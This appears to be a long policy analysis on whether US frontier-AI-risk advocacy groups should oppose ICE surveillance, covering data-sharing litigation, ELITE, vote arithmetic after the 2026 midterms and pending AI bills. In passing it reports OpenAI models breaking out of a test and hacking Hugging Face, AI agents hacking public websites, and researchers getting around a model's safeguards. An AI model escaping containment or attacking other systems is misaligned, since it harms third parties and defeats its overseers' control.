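# Immigration surveillance and bipartisan support for frontier AI legislation: the costs of speaking and of silence

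## What ICE surveillance involves and what positions a group can take on it

US groups that campaign for laws against catastrophic risks from advanced AI have to decide whether to speak out about immigration enforcement. The federal laws they want need Republican votes and, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto, President Trump's signature. But some of their progressive allies want them to oppose the way US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, uses AI and data from other parts of government. Speaking up may lose a group Republican officials who would otherwise have backed its bill, while keeping quiet may lose it support, trust or cooperation among progressives. How much it loses either way depends on what it would be objecting to and how far its objection goes.

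Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier-risk group is an advocacy organisation that mainly aims to prevent catastrophic harm from those models, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a loss of human control. These groups ask legislators for frontier-risk bills, which require developers to do things such as test their models, report incidents or be able to shut a model down. California's SB 1047 included all three requirements. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

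Immigration surveillance is the collection, sharing and analysis of personal data to find, track or select people for immigration enforcement. Little of it depends on frontier AI. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the immigration lawyer Mackler (2026) writes that the government built its systems through ordinary procurement and existing legal powers. A frontier-risk group can therefore say, with some justification, that the subject is outside its field. But Mackler argues that immigration agencies already show the problems that scholars expect from more capable AI in government: decisions come too fast for oversight, and agencies decide how much scrutiny their own systems should get.

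### From a hospital form to an agent's phone

Suppose a woman without legal status arrives at a California emergency room and the hospital enrols her in Medicaid, the joint federal and state health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Federal Medicaid covers only emergency treatment for people in her position, but her record still includes her address, phone number and date of birth. California passes the record to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid.

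Until 2025, CMS had a policy of not sharing Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and ICE had a policy of not using it. In June 2025, CMS began sending this data to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE. On July 9, the agencies signed an agreement that gave ICE direct access to databases with the records of more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, a summary of the states' lawsuit challenging the sharing.

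Court filings in July 2026 showed what happened to the data afterwards. According to NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026), CMS had sent ICE a file on January 7 with data on millions of people, some of them in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Both files went beyond what a federal judge had allowed. ICE then shared improperly obtained data in a Microsoft Teams chat with Palantir, a data analytics company that builds software for the agency. In July the government admitted that CMS had sent ICE the January 7 file again by mistake. ICE staff deleted the new copy, and a day later a wider search found half a dozen users who still had the January one.

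Alberto Briseno, an ICE section chief, told the court that nobody had used the re-sent file for law enforcement. He also said it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had searched for every version of it. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions and that it does not use its customers' data for its own purposes. The filings are good evidence of careless handling, but they do not show that agents used the January file to find anyone.

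Separate evidence connects health data with arrests through ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting), an application that Palantir made for ICE. 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE* includes a version of the guide that agents receive. Agents see a map of potential deportation targets and can open a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" for the person's address. The score draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services, the parent department of CMS, and from other agencies. The address from the hospital form could be one of the inputs. An earlier 404 Media report, *'ELITE'*, drew on internal ICE material and an official's testimony, and found that ICE was using the map to look for places where many people it might detain could be. Fortune (2026) reported that Palantir also has a $30 million contract through 2027 to design ImmigrationOS, a platform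 for tracking immigrants' movements.

*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) cites five ICE officials who said that every ICE deportation officer has the app, ELITE, on an agency phone. ELITE arrived during a hiring surge that added more than 12,000 employees to the agency, and one officer hired then said that recruits could open it before they had full background clearance. The government has never published the privacy assessment that the law requires for ELITE. Objecting to this is different from objecting to deportation itself, since someone who favours strict enforcement could still want to know who is looking at the dossiers.

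An address in a database may be years out of date, so ICE also pays private firms to check it, a practice called skip tracing. In December 2025 ICE gave 13 companies contracts worth up to $1.2 billion in total over two years, as Scripps News' *Small companies score big contracts to search for undocumented immigrants* reported. The firms search government data and the web, watch homes and workplaces in person, and send back photographs and documents that confirm where someone lives or works. They can earn bonuses for results. One contractor belongs to the GEO Group, which runs private detention centres for ICE. Another, Fraud Inc., operates out of an apartment in Conroe, Texas, and could earn more than $25 million.

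According to The Intercept (2025), ICE procurement records put the number of possible targets at up to 1.5 million, and each contractor may receive as many as 50,000 cases a month. The firms work from case files that ICE exports to them and have no direct access to its systems. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE proposes private "bounty hunters" to locate, track, and serve documents* (2025, since updated) reports that by August 2026 ICE had placed new orders worth $57.1 million with 14 firms, each order roughly triple the size of the first ones.

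Contractors also use AI, along with commercial databases, to identify and locate people, according to a Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) report that drew on an analysis by the nonprofit American Immigration Council. 404 Media found that ICE has separately paid hundreds of thousands of dollars to a company that sells "AI agents" for skip tracing. The company advertises that the agents can also map a target's family and associates.

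### What the courts allow

The government has a stronger legal case for sharing Medicaid data than the July disclosures might suggest. Under one statute, any federal agency's information on the identity and location of non-citizens "shall be made available" to DHS on request. Another gives the Secretary of Homeland Security access to further information as the president directs. In a memo, ICE also argued on policy grounds that it needs current addresses to enforce the law and that unlawfully present people's reliance on the old policy deserves "little to no weight".

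Judge Vince Chhabria, an Obama appointee, accepted the core of this. In August 2025 he had blocked the sharing because the agencies had dropped a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation. After they wrote one, he ruled in December that sharing basic data is "clearly authorized by law", though he called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). For the 22 states that sued, CMS may give ICE a person's citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID, but only if the person is in the country unlawfully. If CMS cannot separate that information from health records or from data on citizens and permanent residents, it may not share it. Under the order, ICE may therefore obtain the California patient's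 address but not her diagnosis.

After the January transfers came to light, Chhabria temporarily paused the sharing in late May 2026. The Justice Department meanwhile asked him to widen the order to potentially cover all immigrants without permanent status. On September 3 he refused part of that request, barring ICE from getting the data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on how to protect others who are lawfully but temporarily in the country. He had doubts about giving ICE data on people with Temporary Protected Status or DACA, the programme for immigrants who came as children. It is unclear from coverage of the September ruling whether the May pause still applies.

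ICE has had more trouble getting tax data, whose release Congress restricted after the Watergate scandal. In July 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began processing ICE's requests for the most recent addresses on file for up to 1.28 million people ICE suspected of living in the country unlawfully. The IRS had handed over 47,289 records before a district judge stopped it in November. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that block on September 8, 2026 (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The law requires ICE to supply an address for the taxpayer in its request, but the IRS had accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the administration's argument that the block hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the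 court".

That ruling does not make all such sharing illegal. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that in an earlier case, the same appeals court agreed with the government that the tax code likely permits the IRS to release an address when the proper official files a complete request. In the September ruling, the judges objected to a procedure that let incomplete requests through. The block remains in force while the case proceeds.

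Supporters of the sharing see it as overdue. When the December Medicaid order took effect, NPR (2026) reported that Republicans had argued for decades that undocumented immigrants burden taxpayers, schools and medical systems. But in the states' evidence, officials and health providers described immigrants who left Medicaid or avoided emergency and preventive care out of fear. A group that opposes the sharing itself takes a side in that dispute and opposes a practice that a court has found partly lawful. If it objects only to the breaches, court rulings support its position.

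### Six positions, from silence to defunding

A general surveillance position opposes mass or warrantless surveillance by any agency and does not mention immigration. An ICE-specific position names ICE or immigration enforcement. Within those two types a group has several options, which run from the least to the most confrontational:

1. Silence. The group works on frontier-risk bills and takes no public stance on surveillance.

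2. A general surveillance position. Montana, a Republican-led state, has a law that stops the government from buying cellphone data from brokers, which Gibbons-Shapiro (2026), in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications*, a University of Michigan policy brief, recommends as a model. Companies can hold such positions as well: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a ban on domestic surveillance in its usage policy that limits ICE along with other agencies.

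3. A call for warrants or audits. The group accepts that ICE will use data and AI, and asks for a check on how. Mackler proposes notice to people whom an algorithm has flagged, human review with documented standards, independent audits, and the suspension of any system that lacks a public privacy assessment. She points out that existing law already provides ways to pursue this. Her evidence for audits includes records showing that ICE ran roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the department's public inventory listed 23.

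4. Opposition to a data-sharing agreement. The consumer group Public Citizen brought one of the lawsuits against the tax-data deal. In July 2025 the Congressional Hispanic Caucus led 93 House and Senate Democrats in a brief in that case, and Democratic attorneys general have led the fight over Medicaid.

5. A call to cancel contracts. The target here is the supplier, such as Palantir or a skip-tracing firm. Tech workers put this demand to their own employers in an open letter in January 2026.

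6. A call to defund ICE surveillance. Congress would withhold the money for the technology, whoever sells it.

A call for warrants can be general, requiring every agency to get a warrant before it buys location data, or ICE-specific, requiring this only of ICE. The list ranks demands by how directly they oppose the administration's policy, but Republican reactions may not intensify evenly from one demand to the next. A mild request in hostile language could easily do more damage than a firmer one in neutral language.

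The letter that the digital rights group Fight for the Future (2026) organised is at the far end on both counts. It went to members of Congress on January 20, 2026. The signatories' first choice was for Congress to block any DHS funding bill with money for ICE, which goes well beyond surveillance. Failing that, they wanted tight limits on ICE spending, including a complete moratorium on buying and using surveillance technology such as licence plate readers, drones, facial recognition and data brokers' databases. They cited ELITE by name, wrote of ICE's "reign of terror" and dismissed "milquetoast calls for better identification, bodycams, and training". A frontier-risk group that asked only for audits would probably win little credit with these signatories, and might still annoy Republicans.

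Forty-three organisations signed the letter. They include digital rights and privacy groups such as Access Now and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, immigrant and racial justice organisations, and many local progressive groups from Washington State, among them several chapters of the Indivisible network. None is recognisable as a frontier-risk group. The list doesn't show whether any such group took an ICE-specific position elsewhere, in its own statement or another coalition's letter, or whether the organisers invited any to sign. Their absence is therefore weak evidence that they chose to stay out.

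The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, a 2026 bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, is narrower. It would ban ICE from using facial recognition, whichever company supplied it. This goes further than cancelling one contract but not as far as a general cut in funds. Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) supports the ban as "a great start" towards a broader prohibition that would also cover local police and businesses. The endorsement names no backer other than Markey, so it doesn't show whether any frontier-risk group supported the bill.

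## How many Republican votes a frontier AI bill needs after the 2026 midterms

Losing a Republican's support hurts a frontier-risk group only if its bill needs that Republican's vote, and since the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, a bill needs far fewer Republican votes. Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators in the Congress that convenes in January 2027, counting two who caucus with the party. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) cites the Associated Press for that total. Before the election, Republicans held the Senate 53 to 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026).

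Democrats have won 260 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives. No party has had a larger House majority since the 1990 elections, as Lee (2026) reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. The two seats still open are both in Louisiana, which will hold runoffs on December 12, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026).

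| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | 260 to 262 | 0 |
| Cloture in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 to 262 | 28 to 30 |

Cloture is the Senate vote that ends debate and lets a bill proceed. After cloture, a bill needs only a simple majority, which Democrats have on their own. Before the election, cloture took 13 Republicans, and overriding a veto in the Senate would have taken 20. The table assumes that every member votes and no Democrat defects. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so absences would slightly lower the number needed.

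Ending a Senate filibuster takes four Republicans, or one in eleven of the party's senators. Overriding a veto takes eleven, or one in four, while an override in the House needs only about one Republican in six. If Trump vetoes a frontier-risk bill, the Senate is therefore the harder chamber to override him in.

Suppose that ten Republican senators are open to a bill on testing frontier models, and that three of them turn against it because its best-known backer has called for an end to ICE's contracts. The remaining seven are more than enough for cloture in the new Senate, whereas even all ten would have been too few in the old one. But overriding a veto would take eleven, so losing the three leaves the bill four votes short instead of one, with little hope of surviving a veto. Since the midterms, alienating a few Republicans is less likely to sink a bill, as long as the president signs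 it.

Republican senators may move as a group, though. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that few senators sit near the ideological centre, so a bill written to win four Republicans might shift far enough from the Democrats' starting position to attract a dozen or more. A dozen would be just enough to override a veto. But if Republicans come over in a block, whatever puts off the first few could also put off the rest. And some senators who would vote for a bill would not vote to override a veto by a president of their own party.

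Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override Trump no longer looked inconceivable. He thought they were most likely to form around proposals that return authority from the presidency to Congress. Most frontier-risk bills fit that description poorly because they give a federal agency new powers.

The 60-vote rule will probably survive the next two years. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to abolish the rule. Mesa notes in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* that Schumer has refused to commit either way since the election. Even if the Senate abolished the rule, Trump could still veto bills until January 2029. Budget bills can pass with 51 votes, but strict limits on their contents would probably rule out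 a requirement to test AI models.

A smaller change could matter more for AI legislation. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican who retires in January, have proposed a package that keeps the 60-vote threshold for most bills but lets bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. Adopting the package would take 67 votes. If the Senate did so, the number of Republicans a frontier-risk bill needed might depend on how the package defines "bipartisan".

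### Who decides which bills get a vote

Republicans control the agenda in both chambers until January. In September 2026 two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, but House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation". In the new Congress, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker, will decide what reaches the House floor, and Chuck Schumer will have the most control over the Senate's agenda. Democrats will also chair the committees, which hold hearings and decide which bills advance.

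Progressive goodwill is therefore worth more to a frontier-risk group than it was a year ago. Under a Republican majority, a progressive ally could offer a vote and some publicity. A progressive committee chair can now decide whether a bill gets a hearing, and progressive organisations can lobby leaders who need those organisations' supporters at the next election.

Progressives have less leverage over the final vote in the House. Michele Swers, a professor of American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. But the Democratic majority is wide enough that a bill could pass without any Republican votes even if 42 Democrats voted against it. Progressives who are unhappy with a group's silence on ICE would do more damage by giving its bill a low priority than by voting against it.

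Their votes count for more in the Senate, because every Democrat who opposes cloture has to be replaced by a Republican. Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. If he and two others rejected a testing bill as too weak, the bill would need seven Republicans instead of four. They would be more likely to reject it over its contents than over its supporters' silence on immigration.

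The Democratic caucus also includes new moderates from states that usually vote Republican, as Mesa points out, such as James Talarico of Texas and Adam Hamilton of Kansas. A senator who has just won Kansas may be no more willing than a Republican to be associated with a group that wants to defund ICE surveillance. Speaking out could therefore lose the bill a few Democratic votes as well, which the table above doesn't account for.

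The leadership contest is mixed evidence of how much progressive pressure can achieve. Van Hollen's supporters included progressive groups such as the Democratic Socialists of America, and thousands of people called senators' offices. He forced the first contested election for the post in more than three decades, then lost the secret ballot. Schumer's plan for his first 100 days would move legislation on health care, roll back tariffs and act on other issues with Republicans. An AI bill would have to compete for a place in that plan, and then compete with other AI bills on subjects such as copyright and child protection.

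A bill that wins a floor vote may also not become law. Wallach expects Democrats to pass some popular proposals that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what the party would do after the 2028 election. Progressive allies might help a group get a strong AI bill included among those proposals, but the bill would then serve as a campaign issue without becoming law. Even control of both chambers doesn't guarantee a floor vote. Stevenson recalls that a Democratic Congress never held one on Bill Clinton's health care plan, although narrower bipartisan health laws passed later.

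### The bills and their Republican partners

Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, but they can reuse the text and build on their working relationships if both partners are still in office.

The main Senate bill, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. The two senators asked for a vote in September. In a letter that Solender obtained, they cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." The bill would need four Republican votes for cloture, and Hawley's would be one of them.

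Gold (2026) reported on September 10, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. A second Republican sponsor in the Senate would do more to help a bill reach the votes it needs than several in the House.

The most detailed House proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23. He had been working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, since at least June, when they published a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the July bill as a stand-alone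 measure drawn from a broader package, the Great American AI Act.

Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, are two of the bill's five original cosponsors. The bill's duties grow with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte presents it as a way to give companies clear rules and keep the country ahead in AI. Franklin argues that it leaves smaller developers alone.

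On November 19, Trahan announced "her updated" version of the bill, releasing a section-by-section summary with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). In a Democratic House, the sponsors may well reverse roles, with Trahan in the lead and Obernolte as the partner whose name shows that the bill is bipartisan. Obernolte would then be freer to walk away, and the bill would depend more on his support.

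On the same day, Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, whose text has also not been released yet. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The bill would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy praised it for bringing in "an outside set of eyes" and for letting Utah set its own safeguards.

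Republican support for the two bills therefore can't simply be added together. Obernolte wants uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, while Maloy values the room the SAFE AI Act leaves to the states. A compromise might keep both of them or lose one, regardless of what advocacy groups say about ICE. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input from experts and "safety leaders", so frontier-risk groups have a chance to influence the text. A group that falls out with a sponsor could lose that access, among other things.

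The fourth proposal is the narrowest. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July that would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". They did so days after it emerged that OpenAI models had broken out of a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency such as a loss of control. A company without a kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the department, would decide which companies and models the law covers.

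Two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill, which would give an emergency shutdown power to Homeland Security, the parent department of ICE. A group that backed the bill and condemned ICE surveillance would be in the awkward position of asking Congress to give emergency powers to a department it had accused of abusing its existing ones. Some progressives may dislike the bill because of the department's link to ICE, even if the bill's supporters say nothing about immigration. Moving the shutdown power to another department would ease the problem, but the sponsors would have to find one with the staff and expertise to use it.

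Moran has since launched a House caucus on AI safety with Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Newsweek describes it as the first in Congress to deal specifically with the safety and security risks of advanced AI. Four House Republicans, Moran, Obernolte, Franklin and Maloy, have each put their name to one of these proposals. Even if all four serve in the next Congress, overriding a veto would take at least 24 more Republicans. The four have different records on immigration and may also differ in how willing they are to work with allies who criticise ICE.

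### What Trump has said about AI risk

On September 14, 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX, no different from RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA". He was responding to a week of public warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees about the existential risks of the companies' products. In the post, which Solender links to, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said that China would do nothing to hold AI back, that AI and data centres would be a bigger source of growth than oil or the internet, and that "Destructive Forces" would not stop it during his term.

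Taken at face value, the post makes it unlikely that he would sign any frontier-risk bill. He denies the danger itself, so a sponsor couldn't satisfy him by reducing the paperwork. His comparison with the Russia investigation and his impeachments also suggests that he sees the warnings as an attack by his political enemies. If so, he would see a group that his staff already associated with opposition to ICE as another enemy, and a group with conservative allies might have a better chance of being heard. This is a guess about how he thinks, based on one post.

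His administration has acted differently when it saw a security problem. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned of a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call reported that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality. The department lifted the controls later that month. Since the administration was willing to restrict a model over a cybersecurity flaw, it might accept a bill on testing for such flaws if the sponsors presented it as a national security measure and didn't mention AI takeover. But the controls came before the September post, and an agency's emergency order is weak evidence of what the president would sign.

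After the midterms, White House spokeswoman Lauren Bis told Stevenson that Trump was willing to work with Democrats, but not if they pursued "sham investigations and radical left policies". She was describing his attitude to the new majority in general, so her remark doesn't indicate a change on AI. But it suggests how the White House might treat a bill whose supporters it regards as part of the left.

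Crises can lead to major bipartisan laws. Solender points to the Congress of 2021 and 2022, which passed infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws with votes from both parties after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. President Joe Biden wanted to sign those bills. Sponsors of a frontier-risk bill lack that advantage, but they could try attaching it to something Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill, to make it harder for him to veto.

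### An illustrative calculation

A bill becomes law only if it gets a floor vote, wins enough votes in both chambers, and then gets either the president's signature or an override. Speaking about ICE could help with one of these steps and hurt with another. A simple model multiplies them:

chance of passage = chance of a floor vote × chance of enough votes × chance of signature or override

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. Each is a change from the bill's chances if the question of ICE had never come up. Silence disappoints progressive allies, who then put less pressure on leaders, so the chance of a floor vote falls by 10%. An ICE-specific position pleases those allies and raises that chance by 5%. But it drives away some Republicans, which cuts the chance of enough votes by 10%, and it lowers the chance of a signature or override by 8%.

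| Step | Silence | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Floor vote | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Enough votes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Signature or override | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Passage, relative to the baseline | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The bill is slightly more likely to become law with silence than with speech. If it started with a 10% chance, it would now have a 9% chance with silence and an 8.7% chance with speech.

If nothing a group says about ICE will change whether the president signs the bill, the 8% loss at the signature stage disappears. Speaking then leaves 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 of the baseline, which is better than silence. The group does better to speak as long as the loss at that stage stays below a threshold of just under 5%.

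The loss does vanish if Trump is sure to sign, but if he is sure to veto, the last step is an override, which needs 11 Republican senators and at least 28 House Republicans. The loss from speaking could then exceed 8%, because the bill needs more Republicans on the vote where they have most reason to be loyal to Trump. So his "HOAX" post doesn't free a group to say what it likes about ICE unless an override is also hopeless, and in that case neither speaking nor silence would get the bill passed before 2029.

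The answer is just as sensitive to how progressive allies react to silence. If they don't mind a group keeping quiet, silence leaves the baseline intact and is the better choice even when the president's position is fixed. If their displeasure cuts the chance of a floor vote by about 13%, speaking and silence tie at the original figures.

All of these effects are probably too large for a single group. If they were a tenth as large, silence would leave 0.99 of the baseline and speech would leave 0.987, a difference too small to guide anyone. They would be closer to the original figures if many groups spoke together, or if the one that spoke was a bill's main sponsor outside Congress. Leaders deciding whether to schedule an AI bill will also consider that 91% of Americans want safety guardrails for AI, according to a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites.

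The model also assumes the steps are independent, but they probably aren't. If Binder is right that Republican senators move in blocks, a group that loses the votes needed for cloture is likely to lose those for an override too. A leader may also refuse to schedule a bill that looks certain to fail, so lost Republican votes could reduce the chance of a floor vote. For both reasons, speaking may hurt the bill's chances more than the table shows.

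Other evidence can narrow some of the inputs. Republican sponsors' records on ICE and surveillance help estimate the chance of getting enough votes, since a legislator who shares some of a group's worries has less reason to withdraw support. The use of ICE as a campaign issue against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law, also bears on that chance. The closest evidence on how the president would respond is the administration's treatment of Anthropic and of AI executives who spoke about immigration enforcement, although a company with government contracts has more to lose than an advocacy group. The alliance against preemption can show whether left and right will work together on AI while they disagree about immigration. The cost of silence is the hardest input to estimate, and the main evidence for it is what advocates say about their allies.

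## Republican legislators' records on ICE and on government surveillance

A position on ICE specifically can lose a bill Republican votes only if the Republicans who might support the bill object to that position. Their votes on ICE's budget are some early evidence of whether they would. In July 2025 Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law that gave ICE about $75 billion on top of its regular budget. Obernolte, Maloy and Moran, who have each sponsored or cosponsored a frontier-risk bill in the House, voted for it. So did Hawley, who leads the main Senate bill with Blumenthal, and Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, where much AI legislation starts. Only two House Republicans and three Republican senators voted against the law on final passage.

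The law also extended Trump's tax cuts and cut Medicaid, so a vote for it is weak evidence of how strongly a member feels about ICE. Still, a group that wants Congress to defund ICE surveillance, rather than audit it, is asking all five to take back money they approved. The five differ in how they treat organisations that criticise ICE, which is better evidence than the vote.

### Hawley's letter on anti-ICE protests

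Hawley has gone furthest. The Intercept (2025) reported that in June 2025, as protests against immigration raids spread from Los Angeles, he wrote to several nonprofits that serve immigrant and Latino communities, including the Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights. He was investigating who had paid for what he called the Los Angeles riots.

On February 3, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi about the campaigns against ICE "in Minnesota and nationwide". His office published the full text in *Hawley Urges DOJ to Investigate Left-Wing Dark Money Groups Funding Anti-ICE Protests* (2026). Hawley cited unnamed press reports that rich left-wing organisations and individuals, some with possible ties to the Chinese Communist Party, were financing and coordinating protests that looked spontaneous. He argued that the protests' scale, timing, uniform messages and logistics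 pointed to central planning "inconsistent with lawful domestic advocacy". He also tied the same donor networks to earlier unrest, including the "Stop Cop City" riots in Atlanta.

He then wrote that foreign-linked donors, if involved, might have broken campaign finance law or the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign principal to register with the Justice Department. He also raised possible conspiracy, money laundering and racketeering.

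Coordination is weak evidence of illegality, because lawful national campaigns also hold events on the same day and share slogans. Hawley named no organisation and hedged his legal claims with "if" and "may". He asked for an investigation and offered no finding that anyone had broken the law. The Justice Department did not immediately respond to questions about the letter, according to Fox News' *Anti-ICE activists set up Minneapolis street checkpoint to identify federal agents* (2026). Hawley renewed the request at a hearing, where a witness described a database of grants from networks including George Soros's. "There need to be prosecutions here," Hawley said, in an exchange that Capitol Releases published.

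Hawley's letter complained of riots, intimidation of officers and interference with federal operations, so taken literally it has little to do with a frontier-risk group that publishes a critique of ELITE. But Hawley also treated as suspicious some things that are common among advocacy groups, such as wealthy donors, grants that pass through several nonprofits, and fiscal sponsorship, in which an established nonprofit handles a newer one's money. Some frontier-risk groups fit that description. If one of them signed a letter about ICE's "reign of terror", Hawley's staff could easily portray it as the kind of group he had complained about.

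However, Hawley already works on an AI bill with Blumenthal, a critic of ICE who voted against the 2025 law, as every Democrat did, and has investigated the agency's detention of US citizens. Their disagreement over ICE has not ended their work on the bill. Moran, Obernolte and Maloy also have Democratic partners who voted against the funding. But a Republican sponsor expects Democrats to vote with their party. An advocacy group that describes itself as nonpartisan has more to lose by taking a position specifically on ICE, because the sponsor may stop believing that the group is nonpartisan.

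### Other requests, and what came of them

Other Republicans wrote in similar terms. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Bondi on February 18 to look into foreign influence behind anti-ICE activism. His office's *Senator Banks Urges Administration to Investigate Foreign Influence Behind Anti-ICE Activism* (2026) shows that he meant a broad range of activity, including "protests, economic boycotts, and school walkouts". A call to cancel Palantir's contracts is closer to a boycott than to a riot, so Banks's request comes closer to describing what a frontier-risk group might do. In March the House Oversight Committee (2026) told Bondi that it was examining who funds "organized efforts to impede actions" by ICE.

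Many of these letters concern Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in China who funds left-wing groups. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law tracks the letters in *FARA Congressional Investigations Impacting Nonprofits*. Fox News reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department had opened a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding, so at least one inquiry has gone beyond letters. Like the letters, a grand jury investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing. When Senator Tom Cotton asked for an inquiry into opposition to data centres, he complained that prosecutors had not yet charged any entity in Singham's network under FARA.

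Republicans will lose some of this power in January. According to ICNL, a House committee investigated in 2018 whether four environmental organisations should register as foreign agents, and the investigation ended when Democrats took over the committee in 2019. Hawley will lose the subcommittee chairmanship he used to launch his inquiry into the Los Angeles protests. But the Justice Department will still answer to Trump, and a minority senator can write to it asking for the same things.

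### Suspicion of AI advocacy itself

A group can attract this kind of attention without mentioning immigration. Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans sent Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche a letter dated July 21, 2026, asking him to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence US policy on AI (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026). One of the five, Nathaniel Moran, introduced his "kill switch" bill the same month.

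The six relied mainly on reports by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which described Chinese and Russian state media attacking American AI infrastructure and foreign-connected money reaching nonprofits that oppose data centres. They also cited an OpenAI report on Chinese influence operations in US debates about AI. They asked the department to check whether foreign funders were following disclosure rules and whether any organisation lobbying on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under FARA.

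Like Hawley's letter, this was a request. The members wrote that reports "raise important questions", and they did not accuse any frontier-risk group. Their main target was Singham's network and the Party for Socialism and Liberation. But the request about lobbying covers "public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls", and it isn't limited to socialists or opponents of data centres. It would include a frontier-risk group that campaigns for stricter controls on chip exports to China, even though Beijing opposes those controls.

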